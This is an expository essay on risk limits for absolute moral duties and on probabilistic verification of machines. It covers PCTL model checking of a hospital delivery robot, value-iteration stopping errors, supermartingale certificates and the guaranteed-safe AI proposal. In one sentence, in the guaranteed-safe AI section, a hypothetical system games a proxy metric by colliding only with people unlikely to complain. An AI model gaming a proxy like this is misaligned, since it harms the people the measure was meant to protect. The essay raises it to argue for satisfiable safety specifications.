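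Applying a risk limit to each act separately fails when the risks fall on the same person. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each needing its own drug. If each drug has a 3% chance of harming her, a 5% limit permits each dose, but the full treatment has an 8.7% chance of harming her.

Huemer's objection is more damaging. Joe is a soldier in a just war, and the limit on the risk to any one person is 10%. He can end the war, and save many more lives than he takes, in any of these ways:

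- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and a 90% chance that all are combatants.
- He can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

The per-person limit rules out shooting the brother, because 10.1% is too high. It allows the missile, because no inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk above 10%. If Joe has to choose between the two, he must destroy a city. Such a limit protects each person from being singled out, but it does not restrict how many people come to harm. A machine that exposed each of 5,000 patients to an independent 0.1% risk of injury would satisfy a per-person limit of 1% but would almost certainly injure somebody.

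Patrick Hawley, in *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), keeps a limit on the total risk but changes the order in which the agent decides. As Lee-Stronach reports it, the agent first eliminates every option whose probability of breaking the prohibition is above the threshold, then chooses among the rest, for instance by maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Of the marksman's four options, this eliminates "shoot both", which has a 5.9% probability of breaking the prohibition. He shoots one skier and leaves the other. This removes the contradiction, but ten people die whom he could have saved by taking a risk that the rule would have allowed if the other skier had been the only one.

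Lee-Stronach also describes a case where elimination leaves nothing to choose from. A doctor must treat thirty patients with the same symptoms. For each patient, drug A has a 90% chance of being the right drug and drug B a 10% chance, and the wrong drug does harm. The chance that drug A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, about 4%, so giving it to everyone is roughly 96% likely to harm at least one patient. That exceeds even a very lax threshold of 95%. Giving everyone drug B is worse, and a mixture means giving some patients a drug that will probably harm them, which the doctor's code also forbids. Hawley's procedure therefore eliminates every option, including drug A for everyone, which is plainly the best choice.

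Tarsney defends a threshold on other grounds and answers the complaint that any particular figure is arbitrary. In his example, a man has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. An absolutist ranks the possible outcomes, from worst to best, as breaking a promise, painting without having promised, going to the game without having promised, and keeping a promise. If the chance that he promised is exactly 50%, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to achieve each outcome in this ranking or a better one, and more likely in some cases. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and choosing a dominated option is very hard to justify. At 49%, painting no longer dominates, because going to the game is more likely to achieve at least the second-best outcome. A threshold of one half therefore follows from the ranking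 alone, at least in simple cases.

A threshold of one half is far too permissive for serious harm. Tarsney admits that it would let a judge punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent, so he presents it as a minimum to which an absolutist may add stricter principles. For the case of the skiers, he proposes judging each choice separately, and counting the firing of a single bullet as two choices if the marksman could also have shot the skiers one at a time. If the marksman can only shoot both or neither, the verdict may change, even though the same people live and die. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback but thinks every other solution available to the absolutist is worse.

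### Giving a duty absolute priority

An absolutist can build the duty into the values that the agent weighs instead of setting a threshold. The crudest way is to treat a violation as infinitely bad. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows why this fails, using the example of a doctor who has three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three medicines count as equally bad, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest.

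A better method ranks options by their chance of violating the duty and uses benefits only to break ties. This picks the safest medicine, but it also forbids the doctor to accept even the slightest extra chance of a violation for any benefit, however large. That brings back the paralysis of the rule that *p* must be zero. Lee-Stronach has proposed letting the agent ignore sufficiently small probabilities. But someone then has to choose the threshold, and many risks that are each negligible may not be negligible together.

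Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, showed how ordinary expected utility theory can forbid a certain violation whatever the benefit, yet permit a small risk of one. They let the value of lesser goods grow more and more slowly towards a ceiling, and give the violation a negative value larger than that ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the idea with a ceiling of 100 on the value of saving lives and a value of −1,000 for killing an innocent person. Killing an innocent person for certain is then impermissible, no matter how many lives it would save. But a 5% risk of doing so has an expected value of −50, which saving enough people outweighs. No benefit can justify a risk above 10%, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. The ratio of the two values thus sets the maximum permissible risk, although a smaller risk still needs a large enough benefit to justify it.

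The skier case is still a problem for this approach. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 50 and saving twenty is worth 75, which respects the ceiling. The first shot has an expected disvalue of 30 and an expected benefit of 50, so the marksman should take it. The second shot has the same expected disvalue but adds a benefit of only 25, so he should stop after one. If he had met the second skier on another day and judged that shot alone, he should have fired. The verdict still depends on whether he considers the shots together or separately, and Lee-Stronach accepts in the thesis that the approach needs a principled way to choose between the two.

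There is also a moral objection to letting the value of rescuing people level off. The thousandth person's life would then add less than the first person's, although it is worth just as much to her. Martin Smith considers this the most obvious drawback, and Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024) argue in *Absolutism and its Limits* that putting bounds on the lesser values creates many problems. Lee-Stronach replies in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the good an act does can depend on whether the act is also wrong. On this view, happiness that a society gains by torturing a child has little or no moral value to set against the torture. An absolutist could plausibly believe this, but it is a better justification for discounting benefits obtained by wrongdoing than for discounting the rescue of one more person by an act that only might be wrong.

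The same article proves a result that applies directly to fixed limits on risk, where the verdict on an act depends only on its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, not on the alternatives. If a rule of this kind always gives a verdict, allows some risky acts and absolutely forbids others that are not certain to do wrong, it cannot guarantee the same verdict on the same conduct when it is described as one long act instead of many short ones. It also cannot always rank the less wrongful of two equally beneficial options higher, because it forbids both once they exceed the limit. A robot with a fixed limit would have this second problem if its brakes failed and every remaining manoeuvre was too dangerous. The unmanned aircraft of Dennis and colleagues could still act in such a situation because its software ranked the options against each other.

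Huemer concludes that it is better to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is certain to occur counts against an act with some large but finite weight *W*, then a violation with probability *p* counts with weight *p* × *W*, and the paradoxes do not arise. This gives up the strict duty, since enough good could outweigh even a killing that is certain to occur. Seth Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* also rejects thresholds for decisions about killing, in favour of a broader decision-theoretic approach. Of the replies that keep the duty strict, Lazar and Lee-Stronach's bounded version seems best to me, because it allows ordinary risks and still forbids acts that are certain to violate the duty. But violations are rarely certain, so in nearly all real decisions its adherents would weigh probabilities against benefits much as Huemer does.

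### Three formal responses for machines

Computer scientists who give ethical rules to machines have to make the same choice and write it down precisely. Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein separate the task from the ethics in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021). They represent the task as a Markov decision process, with rewards for completing it, and use a moral principle to classify every policy as acceptable or unacceptable. The planning software then looks for the acceptable policy with the highest expected reward.

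The label is always Boolean, but its criterion varies with the ethical theory. In one version, based on divine command theory, a policy is unacceptable if it ever selects an action with any chance of leading to a forbidden state. This requires *p* to be zero, and in some settings no policy can satisfy it. In another, based on W. D. Ross's theory of duties that can outweigh one another, neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and a policy is acceptable only if its expected total penalty stays within a tolerance that someone chooses. The designers can calculate how much expected reward the machine loses by complying, which the paper calls the price of morality.

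Colin Shea-Blymyer and Houssam Abbas go in the opposite direction and derive obligations from expected values. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) adapts a logic by John Horty that Bringsjord and colleagues had used for their hospital robots. Roughly, an agent ought to bring something about if every action with the highest expected value brings it about. The expected values are computed from rewards and probabilities, but the statement that an agent has a certain obligation is still either true or false, and a model checker can determine which. The paper also gives an algorithm that changes a policy so that it meets a stated obligation.

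This logic helps researchers find out what a trained agent is in effect trying to do. It offers less protection to a strict duty, because an obligation exists only as long as the rewards support it. If the reward for fast delivery were high enough, the logic could oblige the agent to take the corridor where a collision is more likely.

*Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (2018), by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Matt Webster, leaves the machine's rules unchanged and calculates what follows from them. A model checker made for agent programs first explores every state the program can reach, then exports the result as a model that other checkers can read. One of these, PRISM, can compute probabilities that the first checker cannot express. The agent's beliefs and its rules for choosing remain Boolean, so it either believes that a person is in danger or does not. Events around the agent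 are given numerical probabilities, as is the final outcome. The rescue robot's 72% chance of losing one of its two humans was calculated with the same combination of tools. The robot's program does not refer to that figure, and the designers have to decide whether it is acceptable.

All three methods still end in a yes or no. A numerical limit, such as at most a 0.1% probability of a collision in a year of deliveries, is a rule that a policy either keeps or breaks, and it covers everything the policy might do that year. This removes the conflict between Jackson and Smith's two shots, because both belong to one policy and the limit applies to that policy's total risk rather than to each shot. But whether the robot may take a small risk this morning then depends on how many other risks its policy will take before the end of the year, which is the same drawback Huemer found in the courts.

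Moral philosophers object that any choice of period or group is arbitrary. That matters less for a specification, which people write for a particular purpose and can publish and revise. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it unworkable to require institutions to keep the probability of ever harming an innocent person below a fixed threshold. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "ever", because over an unlimited time even a tiny constant risk approaches certainty. A one-year limit avoids this problem, but it must still specify whether it applies to each robot or to all of them together. If a thousand robots each have an independent 0.1% chance of hitting somebody in a year, each meets a limit of 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of them hits somebody is 63%.

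## How a limit on the probability of harm is stated and computed, from 1994

A hospital that wants to limit the risk from its delivery robot has to write the limit in a form that a computer can check. The usual notation is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. It builds on an older logic for describing how a system behaves over time, in which a user can require that all of the system's possible runs have some property, or that at least one does. PCTL replaces "all" and "at least one" with a condition on the probability that a run has the property.

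A limit on collisions looks like this:

P≤0.0005 [ F collision ]

F is short for "finally" and means "at some point in the future". The whole formula therefore means "the probability of ever reaching a collision state is at most 0.0005". The pattern P≤*p* [ F unsafe ] works for any harm if somebody has marked the states of the world model in which that harm has happened. Katoen points out in the lecture notes *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that the formula as a whole is still Boolean, with the number serving as a threshold.

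PCTL can also put a deadline on the event, as in F≤100, which means "within the next 100 steps". A robot can easily meet a limit on harm by doing nothing, since it won't hit anyone in the corridor if it never leaves the pharmacy. The hospital can exclude this by adding a requirement that uses the operator U, for "until", such as P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U delivered ]. This means that, with a probability of at least 99%, the robot delivers the medicine without hitting anyone first. Control engineers call this kind of requirement "reach-avoid".

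Checking a formula against a given finite model is routine, but determining whether any system could satisfy the formula is much harder. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025) shows that this question is highly undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it for every formula. A hospital with a long list of probabilistic requirements therefore has no general test for whether they contradict one another.

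### The worst case over all policies

To check that a limit holds under every policy, the verifier compares the limit with the highest probability of harm that any policy can produce. If only one policy needs to meet the limit, the verifier uses the lowest probability instead. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses separate operators, Pmax and Pmin, for the two cases.

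There are infinitely many policies, since a policy may depend on the whole history so far. The verifier does not have to try them all. For the probability of reaching a given set of states, some policy that depends only on the current state always achieves the maximum, and another achieves the minimum. A finite model has only finitely many such policies if they don't choose actions at random, and the verifier can find the maximum and minimum by solving a set of equations.

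Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, set out the standard equations. Let *x*(*s*) be the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state *s*. Then:

- *x*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe;
- *x*(*s*) = 0 if no policy can lead from *s* to an unsafe state;
- otherwise, *x*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′), where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′.

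An action's risk is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching each, and a state's risk is the highest risk among its actions. To find the lowest risk, the verifier replaces "max" with "min" and changes the zero case to cover every state from which some policy is certain to avoid harm.

The zero case is needed because the last equation does not always have a single solution. If the robot parks in a bay and stays there forever, the equation for the bay is *x* = *x*, which any number satisfies. The verifier finds such states in advance by searching the model's graph and sets their risk to 0.

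### A delivery robot with two routes

Suppose the hospital robot can take either of two routes to the ward. Each attempt ends with a delivery, a return to the start because something blocked the way, or a collision:

| Route | Delivers | Returns to the start | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Detour | 0.90 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 |

After a return, the robot tries again. Let *x* be the probability that the task ends in a collision if the robot always takes the direct route. It can collide on this attempt, with probability 0.001, or return to the start, with probability 0.049, and face the same risk *x* again:

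*x* = 0.001 + 0.049*x*

This gives 0.951*x* = 0.001, so *x* is about 0.00105. For the detour, *x* = 0.0001 + 0.0999*x*, so *x* is about 0.00011. Under a limit of 0.0005, only the detour passes. If the limit has to hold for every policy, the model fails because the robot can still choose the direct route. The hospital would have to set the robot's policy to the detour or remove the direct route from its options.

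A risk bound also permits some mixtures of the two routes. A robot that starts with the detour and switches to the direct route after a return has a collision risk of 0.0001 + 0.0999 × 0.00105, or about 0.0002, which is within the limit. It could also choose at random before each attempt, as long as it took the direct route no more than about 40% of the time. Because the detour alone stays below the limit, a designer can allow some use of the direct route, which more often succeeds at the first attempt.

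Neither route satisfies "never collide", and no mixture of them does either. In a finite model, a strict ban is equivalent to the same formula with *p* = 0. Any run that reaches a collision does so after finitely many steps, each with a probability above zero, so the product of those probabilities is also above zero. If the probability of a collision is zero under every policy, then no path in the model leads to one. The equivalence does not extend to requirements about a whole endless run, as with the coin that is tossed forever.

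The detour's 0.00011 is the risk of collision per task, where a task lasts until the robot delivers or collides. At 27 tasks a day, the robot completes about 10,000 a year. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one collision in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00011)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 67%. To keep the yearly risk below 0.0005, the hospital would need a risk per task of about one in 20 million, some 2,200 times lower than the detour's. With ten such robots, a collision somewhere in the hospital within the year is practically certain. Whether the robot meets the limit of 0.0005 therefore depends on whether the limit applies to a step, a task, a year or a fleet.

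The model determines how much work the limit applies to, because F covers whatever the model covers. If the model ends with the delivery, the limit applies to one delivery. For a yearly limit, the modeller has to extend the model to a year of work, for instance by adding a counter for completed tasks, which multiplies the number of states by up to 10,000. Solving the model of one task and combining the results by hand, as in the calculation above, takes less computation but works only if one task does not affect the next.

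### When a computed probability is too low

The equation for two routes can be solved by hand, but a model with millions of states has millions of equations, which programs usually solve by value iteration. The program first sets every unknown risk to 0, then repeatedly inserts the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations to get better ones. For the direct route, this produces 0.001, then 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.001 = 0.001049, then 0.001051, and so on. After *k* rounds, the value is the probability of a collision within the first *k* attempts, which rises towards the true answer without passing it.

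Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, gives exact answers in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that value iteration can take exponentially long in unfavourable cases but is often much faster in practice.

It is hard to know when to stop the calculation. Model checkers traditionally stopped when two successive rounds differed by less than some small amount, such as one millionth. This test is poor because a small change may mean only that the calculation is moving slowly. Suppose a modeller describes the robot in very short time steps. In each step, the robot has a one in two million chance of colliding and the same chance of delivering. Otherwise, nothing changes. Since the two endings are equally likely, the true risk of a collision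 is one half. But after one round, value iteration gives 0.0000005, which differs from the starting value of 0 by less than a millionth, so the program stops and reports a risk of one in two million.

Real tools have made this mistake, though less dramatically. Quatmann and Katoen ran the two leading probabilistic model checkers, PRISM and Storm, on a tiny model whose correct answer is 0.75. With the precision set to one millionth, both returned 0.7248. With a setting a hundred times finer, they returned 0.7497, which is still off by far more than the setting suggests. This error is dangerous because value iteration from 0 approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes a harm look less probable than it is. If the event in this model had been a robot collision and the limit had been 0.73, both programs would have reported at the first setting that the robot met the limit when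 it actually exceeded it.

Nobody had a reliable stopping rule until the 2010s, according to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), and every model checker made do with a best effort that guaranteed nothing. The repair is simple. The program runs a second calculation alongside the first, starting from 1 instead of 0, so that its values fall towards the answer from above. The truth always lies between the two. For the robot's two routes, the first four rounds are:

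| Round | Direct, from below | Direct, from above | Detour, from below | Detour, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001000 | 0.050000 | 0.000100 | 0.100000 |
| 2 | 0.001049 | 0.003450 | 0.000110 | 0.010090 |
| 3 | 0.001051 | 0.001169 | 0.000111 | 0.001108 |
| 4 | 0.001052 | 0.001057 | 0.000111 | 0.000211 |

The verifier can reject the direct route after one round, because the route's risk is at least 0.001 and the limit is 0.0005. The detour passes in the fourth round, when the value from above drops below the limit. The verifier needs the values from above to show that a robot keeps a limit, because the values from below can only show that it breaks one. The values from above are sound bounds at whichever round the calculation stops.

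The calculation from above can get stuck if the robot can go round in circles. If the robot can "wait" at the start, waiting carries the risk already assigned to the start. The worst action there therefore has at least that risk, and a value that begins at 1 stays at 1. The remedy is to merge each group of states in which the robot could circulate forever into a single state, keeping only the actions that lead out of the group.

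Sound methods can also take a lot of computing. On the tiny model for which they had given misleading results, PRISM and Storm needed about 300,000 rounds to bring the two values together. Quatmann and Katoen therefore proposed another method, which calculates the probability of reaching the event within *k* steps and the probability that the outcome is still open after *k* steps. Later steps can add at most the second probability to the first, and usually add much less, so the program gets an upper limit without a separate calculation from 1. In their tests on a large set of benchmarks, this method was about 20% faster on average. Researchers have since extended the two-sided approach to games in which a robot and an opponent choose their moves at the same time, as in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025).

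### Probabilities that lie within a range

So far, the detour's collision probability has been exactly 0.0001. A hospital would have to estimate this probability from trials or records, and would probably get only a range. Suppose it knows only that the probability is between 0.0001 and 0.0005, while the probability of a return stays at 0.0999. In the worst case, the equation becomes *x* = 0.0005 + 0.0999*x*, so *x* is about 0.00056 and the detour does not meet the limit of 0.0005.

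The robot may still be safe enough, since its risk per task could be as low as 0.00011, but the hospital cannot show that it is. More observations could narrow the range, but the top of the range would have to fall to 0.00045. Uncertainty about harmless events can also raise the worst case. If the robot might return to the start on up to 20% of attempts, it could make more attempts per task, and the worst-case risk rises to 0.0005/0.8, or 0.000625.

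Models of this kind have intervals in place of some or all of their exact probabilities. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a policy must work for every system whose probabilities lie within the intervals. People often picture this as a contest in which the robot chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent, usually called "nature", chooses the most damaging probabilities that the intervals allow. In each round of value iteration, nature gives the worst next state as much probability as its interval allows, then the second worst, and so on, while keeping the total at 1.

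PRISM can solve such models with this robust form of value iteration. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) shows that the modeller only has to write a range, such as [0.85, 0.95], in place of a single probability.

The calculation is manageable because nature chooses separately for each state and action, an assumption that *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) calls rectangularity. This can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose visitors crowd either the lobby or the ward corridor, depending on the time of day, but never both at once. Separate intervals allow nature to crowd both, so the computed risk is higher than it could be on any real day. Modellers can express the connection by writing the probabilities as formulas with shared parameters, but those models are harder to solve. A pessimistic bound is still sound as long as the true probabilities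 are within the intervals and the model has no other errors.

### PRISM, Storm and the number of states

In PRISM's modelling language, the whole robot takes two lines, with state 0 for the start, 1 for a delivery and 2 for a collision:

```
[direct] s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=1) + 0.049:(s'=0) + 0.001:(s'=2);
[detour] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.0999:(s'=0) + 0.0001:(s'=2);
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F s=2 ]` then returns the worst-case probability of a collision. Storm, a similar tool from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, can read PRISM's language. Engineers have used such tools on security protocols, power management and models of biological pathways, and researchers are now applying them to AI products. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* describes one project in which Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker are using PRISM to evaluate AI systems that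 manage business processes.

The main obstacle is the number of states. If the hospital floor has 100 squares, there are 100 states for the robot's position alone. With three people who can each be on any square, there are 100⁴, or 100 million. Ten battery levels raise the total to a billion. Every new feature multiplies the total, which computer scientists call the state explosion problem.

Several methods reduce the computation needed for models with many states. Symbolic methods store large groups of similar states in one compact diagram, which works well if the model is regular. A program can also concentrate on the states that a run is likely to visit. This is safe if the program computes upper and lower limits on the risk. For the upper limit, it assigns a risk of 1 to every state it has not explored. If the robot enters the unexplored part with a probability of at most 0.00001, that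 part adds at most 0.00001 to the upper limit, even if it contains billions of states.

These methods are not enough for a system with infinitely many states, such as a real robot, whose position and speed vary continuously. *On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (2009) extended PCTL to such systems. The mathematics carries over quite smoothly, but the computation is harder. According to *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026), the methods that give exact values require a grid over the state space, and the number of cells grows very rapidly, just as the number of states does.

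### Certificates for continuous systems

The alternative is to look for a certificate, a function that provably overestimates the risk at every state. This is easier than computing the risk itself, as the detour shows. The detour's exact risk solves the equation *x* = 0.0001 + 0.0999*x*, but any number *v* that satisfies the inequality 0.0001 + 0.0999*v* ≤ *v* is an upper bound on that risk. A guess of *v* = 0.0002 works, since the left-hand side is then about 0.00012. This proves, without solving the equation, that the risk is at most 0.0002.

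Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, state the general rule. The certificate is a function *V* that gives each state a number, with three properties:

- *V* is never negative;
- *V* is at least 1 at every unsafe state;
- from any safe state, the expected value of *V* after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of *V*. If the system reaches an unsafe state with probability *q*, those runs contribute at least *q* × 1 to the expected value of *V*, and the other runs cannot lower it because *V* is never negative. The expected value never rises above its starting value, so *q* cannot exceed that value. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale, a term from the mathematics of gambling.

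Abate and colleagues illustrate their method with a gambler whose winnings go up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49, and who stops at 0. Suppose the gambler starts with 10 and the event to avoid is reaching 50. The function *V*(*n*) = (1 − (49/51)ⁿ) / (1 − (49/51)⁵⁰) is 0 at 0 and 1 at 50, and in between, its expected value doesn't change from one step to the next. Its value at 10 is about 0.38, so the probability of reaching 50 is at most about 38%. In this case, the bound equals the true probability. Checking that *V* is a valid certificate takes one line of algebra about a single step, although the games can be of any length.

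A stochastic barrier function is a more lenient certificate that covers a limited period. The function must again be at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe. It must be at most η at the start, and its expected value may rise by at most β at each step. The probability of harm within *N* steps is then at most η + *N*β. With η = 0.0001 and β = 0.00001, for example, the bound is 0.0002 for ten steps, about 1% for a thousand, and 10% for ten thousand. At 100,000 steps it exceeds 1 and is useless, since no probability can be higher than 1. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software toolbox that constructs these functions. The toolbox assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve. All its benchmarks covered ten steps, on systems with one to six dimensions, where a dimension is one continuously varying quantity such as a speed or an angle. Older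 tools tested in the paper often ran out of memory or returned only the trivial result that the probability of staying safe is at least 0.

Checking a certificate is easier than finding one. The classical approach uses an optimisation program to search only among polynomials that are sums of squares, which cannot be negative. This becomes slow for complicated systems, so many researchers now train a neural network to be the certificate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a 2026 tutorial, stresses that because of approximation errors, a learned certificate provides no guarantee until someone has verified it.

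In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) alternate between training and verification. One program trains the network, and another looks for states where the conditions fail and sends them back as further training examples. The verifier cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid of points and uses a limit on how steeply the function can change to cover the gaps between them. Steeper functions need finer grids, so proving a higher level of safety takes more computation. If the function starts at 1 or less, it has to climb to a million wherever the system is unsafe to prove a success probability of 99.9999%. Badings and colleagues instead trained the network to represent the logarithm of the function, which only has to climb to about 14. They could then prove 99.9999% on four two-dimensional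 test problems, in average times of 42 to 175 seconds.

Some researchers have also tried to get a certificate from reinforcement learning with little extra work. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error and estimates how much future reward to expect from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitably chosen rewards, these estimates already contain a valid certificate for any policy that meets its specification with probability 1. Their theorem covers continuous systems, but their experiments used small grid worlds, for which PRISM could confirm the answers.

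Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) give a good measure of the current scale in *Training with Hard Constraints*. They divide the state space into cells, calculate how badly the network could violate the conditions anywhere in each cell, and train it until the worst possible violation is zero. The certificate is then valid and needs no separate verification. They used this method to prove that a family of standard test systems reaches its goal safely with a probability of at least 95%. On a desktop processor, this took 14 seconds in two dimensions, 11 minutes in three, 71 minutes in four and almost 32 hours in five, where it used 342,208 cells. They also trained a controller and a certificate together for a three-dimensional model of the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, as it changes from hovering to forward flight. This took almost 23 hours and also gave a 95% guarantee.

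A 95% guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 0.05, which is 100 times the limit of 0.0005 in the robot example. The XV-15 controller succeeded in every simulated flight, so its true risk is probably much lower, but the proof does not establish that.

For systems with more dimensions, Kong and colleagues check the conditions at randomly sampled states instead of in every cell. With a million samples, a ten-dimensional system took about a minute and a half. This gives a weaker result, which is that, with very high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region that makes up at most 0.013% of the state space, as measured by the sampling. This percentage is a share of the states and not a probability of harm, because a system could pass through that region on every run. The certificate's figure of more than 99.999% for reaching the goal safely is proved only if the conditions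 hold there too.

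## The guaranteed-safe AI proposal and the British programme to build it, 2024 to 2026

Regulators set numerical limits on the probability of accidents in nuclear power and civil aviation long before anyone proposed them for AI. In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals for people who live near a nuclear plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from other causes. The Commission's staff put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about one in 2,000 a year, which makes the limit for reactor accidents about one in two million. Engineers mostly work with the probability of serious damage to the reactor core, which is easier to calculate and should be at most one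 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A hundred reactors that just met this limit would have one such accident a century on average.

The aviation figure is much lower. In a 1988 circular on aircraft systems (AC 25.1309-1A), the US Federal Aviation Administration asked that any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains why. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. A new design should do no worse, so its system failures together may cause at most one catastrophe in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among them, which gives one in a billion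 for each. Because they set the total first, they avoided the problem of the marksman's two shots.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect some AI systems to become at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear plants, and argue that such systems should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to demonstrate that any system above some level of risk or capability is safe. Society could then set a societal risk curve, which gives the maximum yearly frequency allowed for accidents of each size. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

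The paper proposes no such figures for AI. Copying aviation's figures would not be enough, because engineers calculate the risk of an airliner's failures largely from the known failure rates of its parts, and they have no comparable rates for an AI system that makes its own plans. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead calculate the risk from a model of how the system's actions affect the world.

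### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The paper has seventeen authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee and meets three conditions:

- the specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation;
- the verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model;
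- the world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, errs on the side of caution.

"Guaranteed" has a broader meaning here than a reader would expect. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a sound bound, but also an estimate that is certain to become exact only with unlimited computing.

An appendix restates the definition with four mathematical objects:

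- a policy π, which takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next actions;
- a world model *m*, which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation;
- a specification ψ, which takes a policy and a world model and returns a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1;
- a verifier *V*, which computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*) and returns a set of numbers between 0 and 1.

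The system qualifies if *V*(π, *m*) lies in some permissible set.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single distribution for each state and action. By using a set of distributions instead, a modeller can also represent Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. For a visitor in a hospital corridor, the set might include every way of walking below a certain speed, and the verifier would have to check them all.

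On its detour, the delivery robot has a collision probability between 0.0001 and 0.0005 per attempt. The world model returns one distribution for each value in that range. Here ψ is the highest possible probability of a collision per task, which is about 0.00056. The verifier might return a range of 0.00055 to 0.00057. If the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.0005, the robot fails. If better records lowered the highest collision probability per attempt to 0.0004, ψ would fall to about 0.00044 and the robot could pass.

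The hospital can require that the robot never collide by keeping the same ψ and shrinking the permissible set to the single number 0, or by using a Boolean specification, where ψ takes only the values 0 and 1. The framework therefore includes the strict ban as its most demanding case. Mitsch and colleagues' proof that a robot is never moving when it hits someone would count as a guarantee of this kind, with their assumptions about obstacles as the world model.

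A verifier may also run indefinitely and return better and better answers, as two-sided value iteration does when it closes in on a risk from above and below. (The formula for this in the appendix has the inclusion the wrong way round, so that the ranges would widen over time. This is evidently a slip.)

Dalrymple and colleagues insist that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely, to relieve what they call optimisation pressure. This distinguishes a specification from the reward that a reinforcement learning system tries to maximise. A system rewarded for every delivery can always get more reward by delivering more, whereas a robot whose collision risk is already below the limit does not satisfy the specification any better by lowering it further. Relieving the pressure matters because designers usually measure harm through a proxy, such as the number of collisions that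 staff report. A system under strong pressure to improve the proxy may do so without reducing the real harm, for instance by colliding only with people who are unlikely to complain.

The paper also defines harm using causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable from the ones that influence it. The equations can be used to calculate what would have happened if something had been different. Every outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and the model includes a default utility for what people normally expect in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one.

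Suppose the default for a patient in the corridor is 0.9. The robot harms her if it drives on and knocks her over, leaving her at 0.4, when waiting would have left her at 0.9. If it brings her medicine on time but could also have brought flowers, it does not harm her, because she is no worse off than the default.

The choice of default determines much of the ethical judgement. In an intensive-care example from Bringsjord and colleagues, a robot could withhold an expensive painkiller from a patient in extreme pain. Withholding the drug is harm if the default is a patient who gets proper treatment, but only a failure to help if the default is the pain he is already in. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point, and concede that building it into a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

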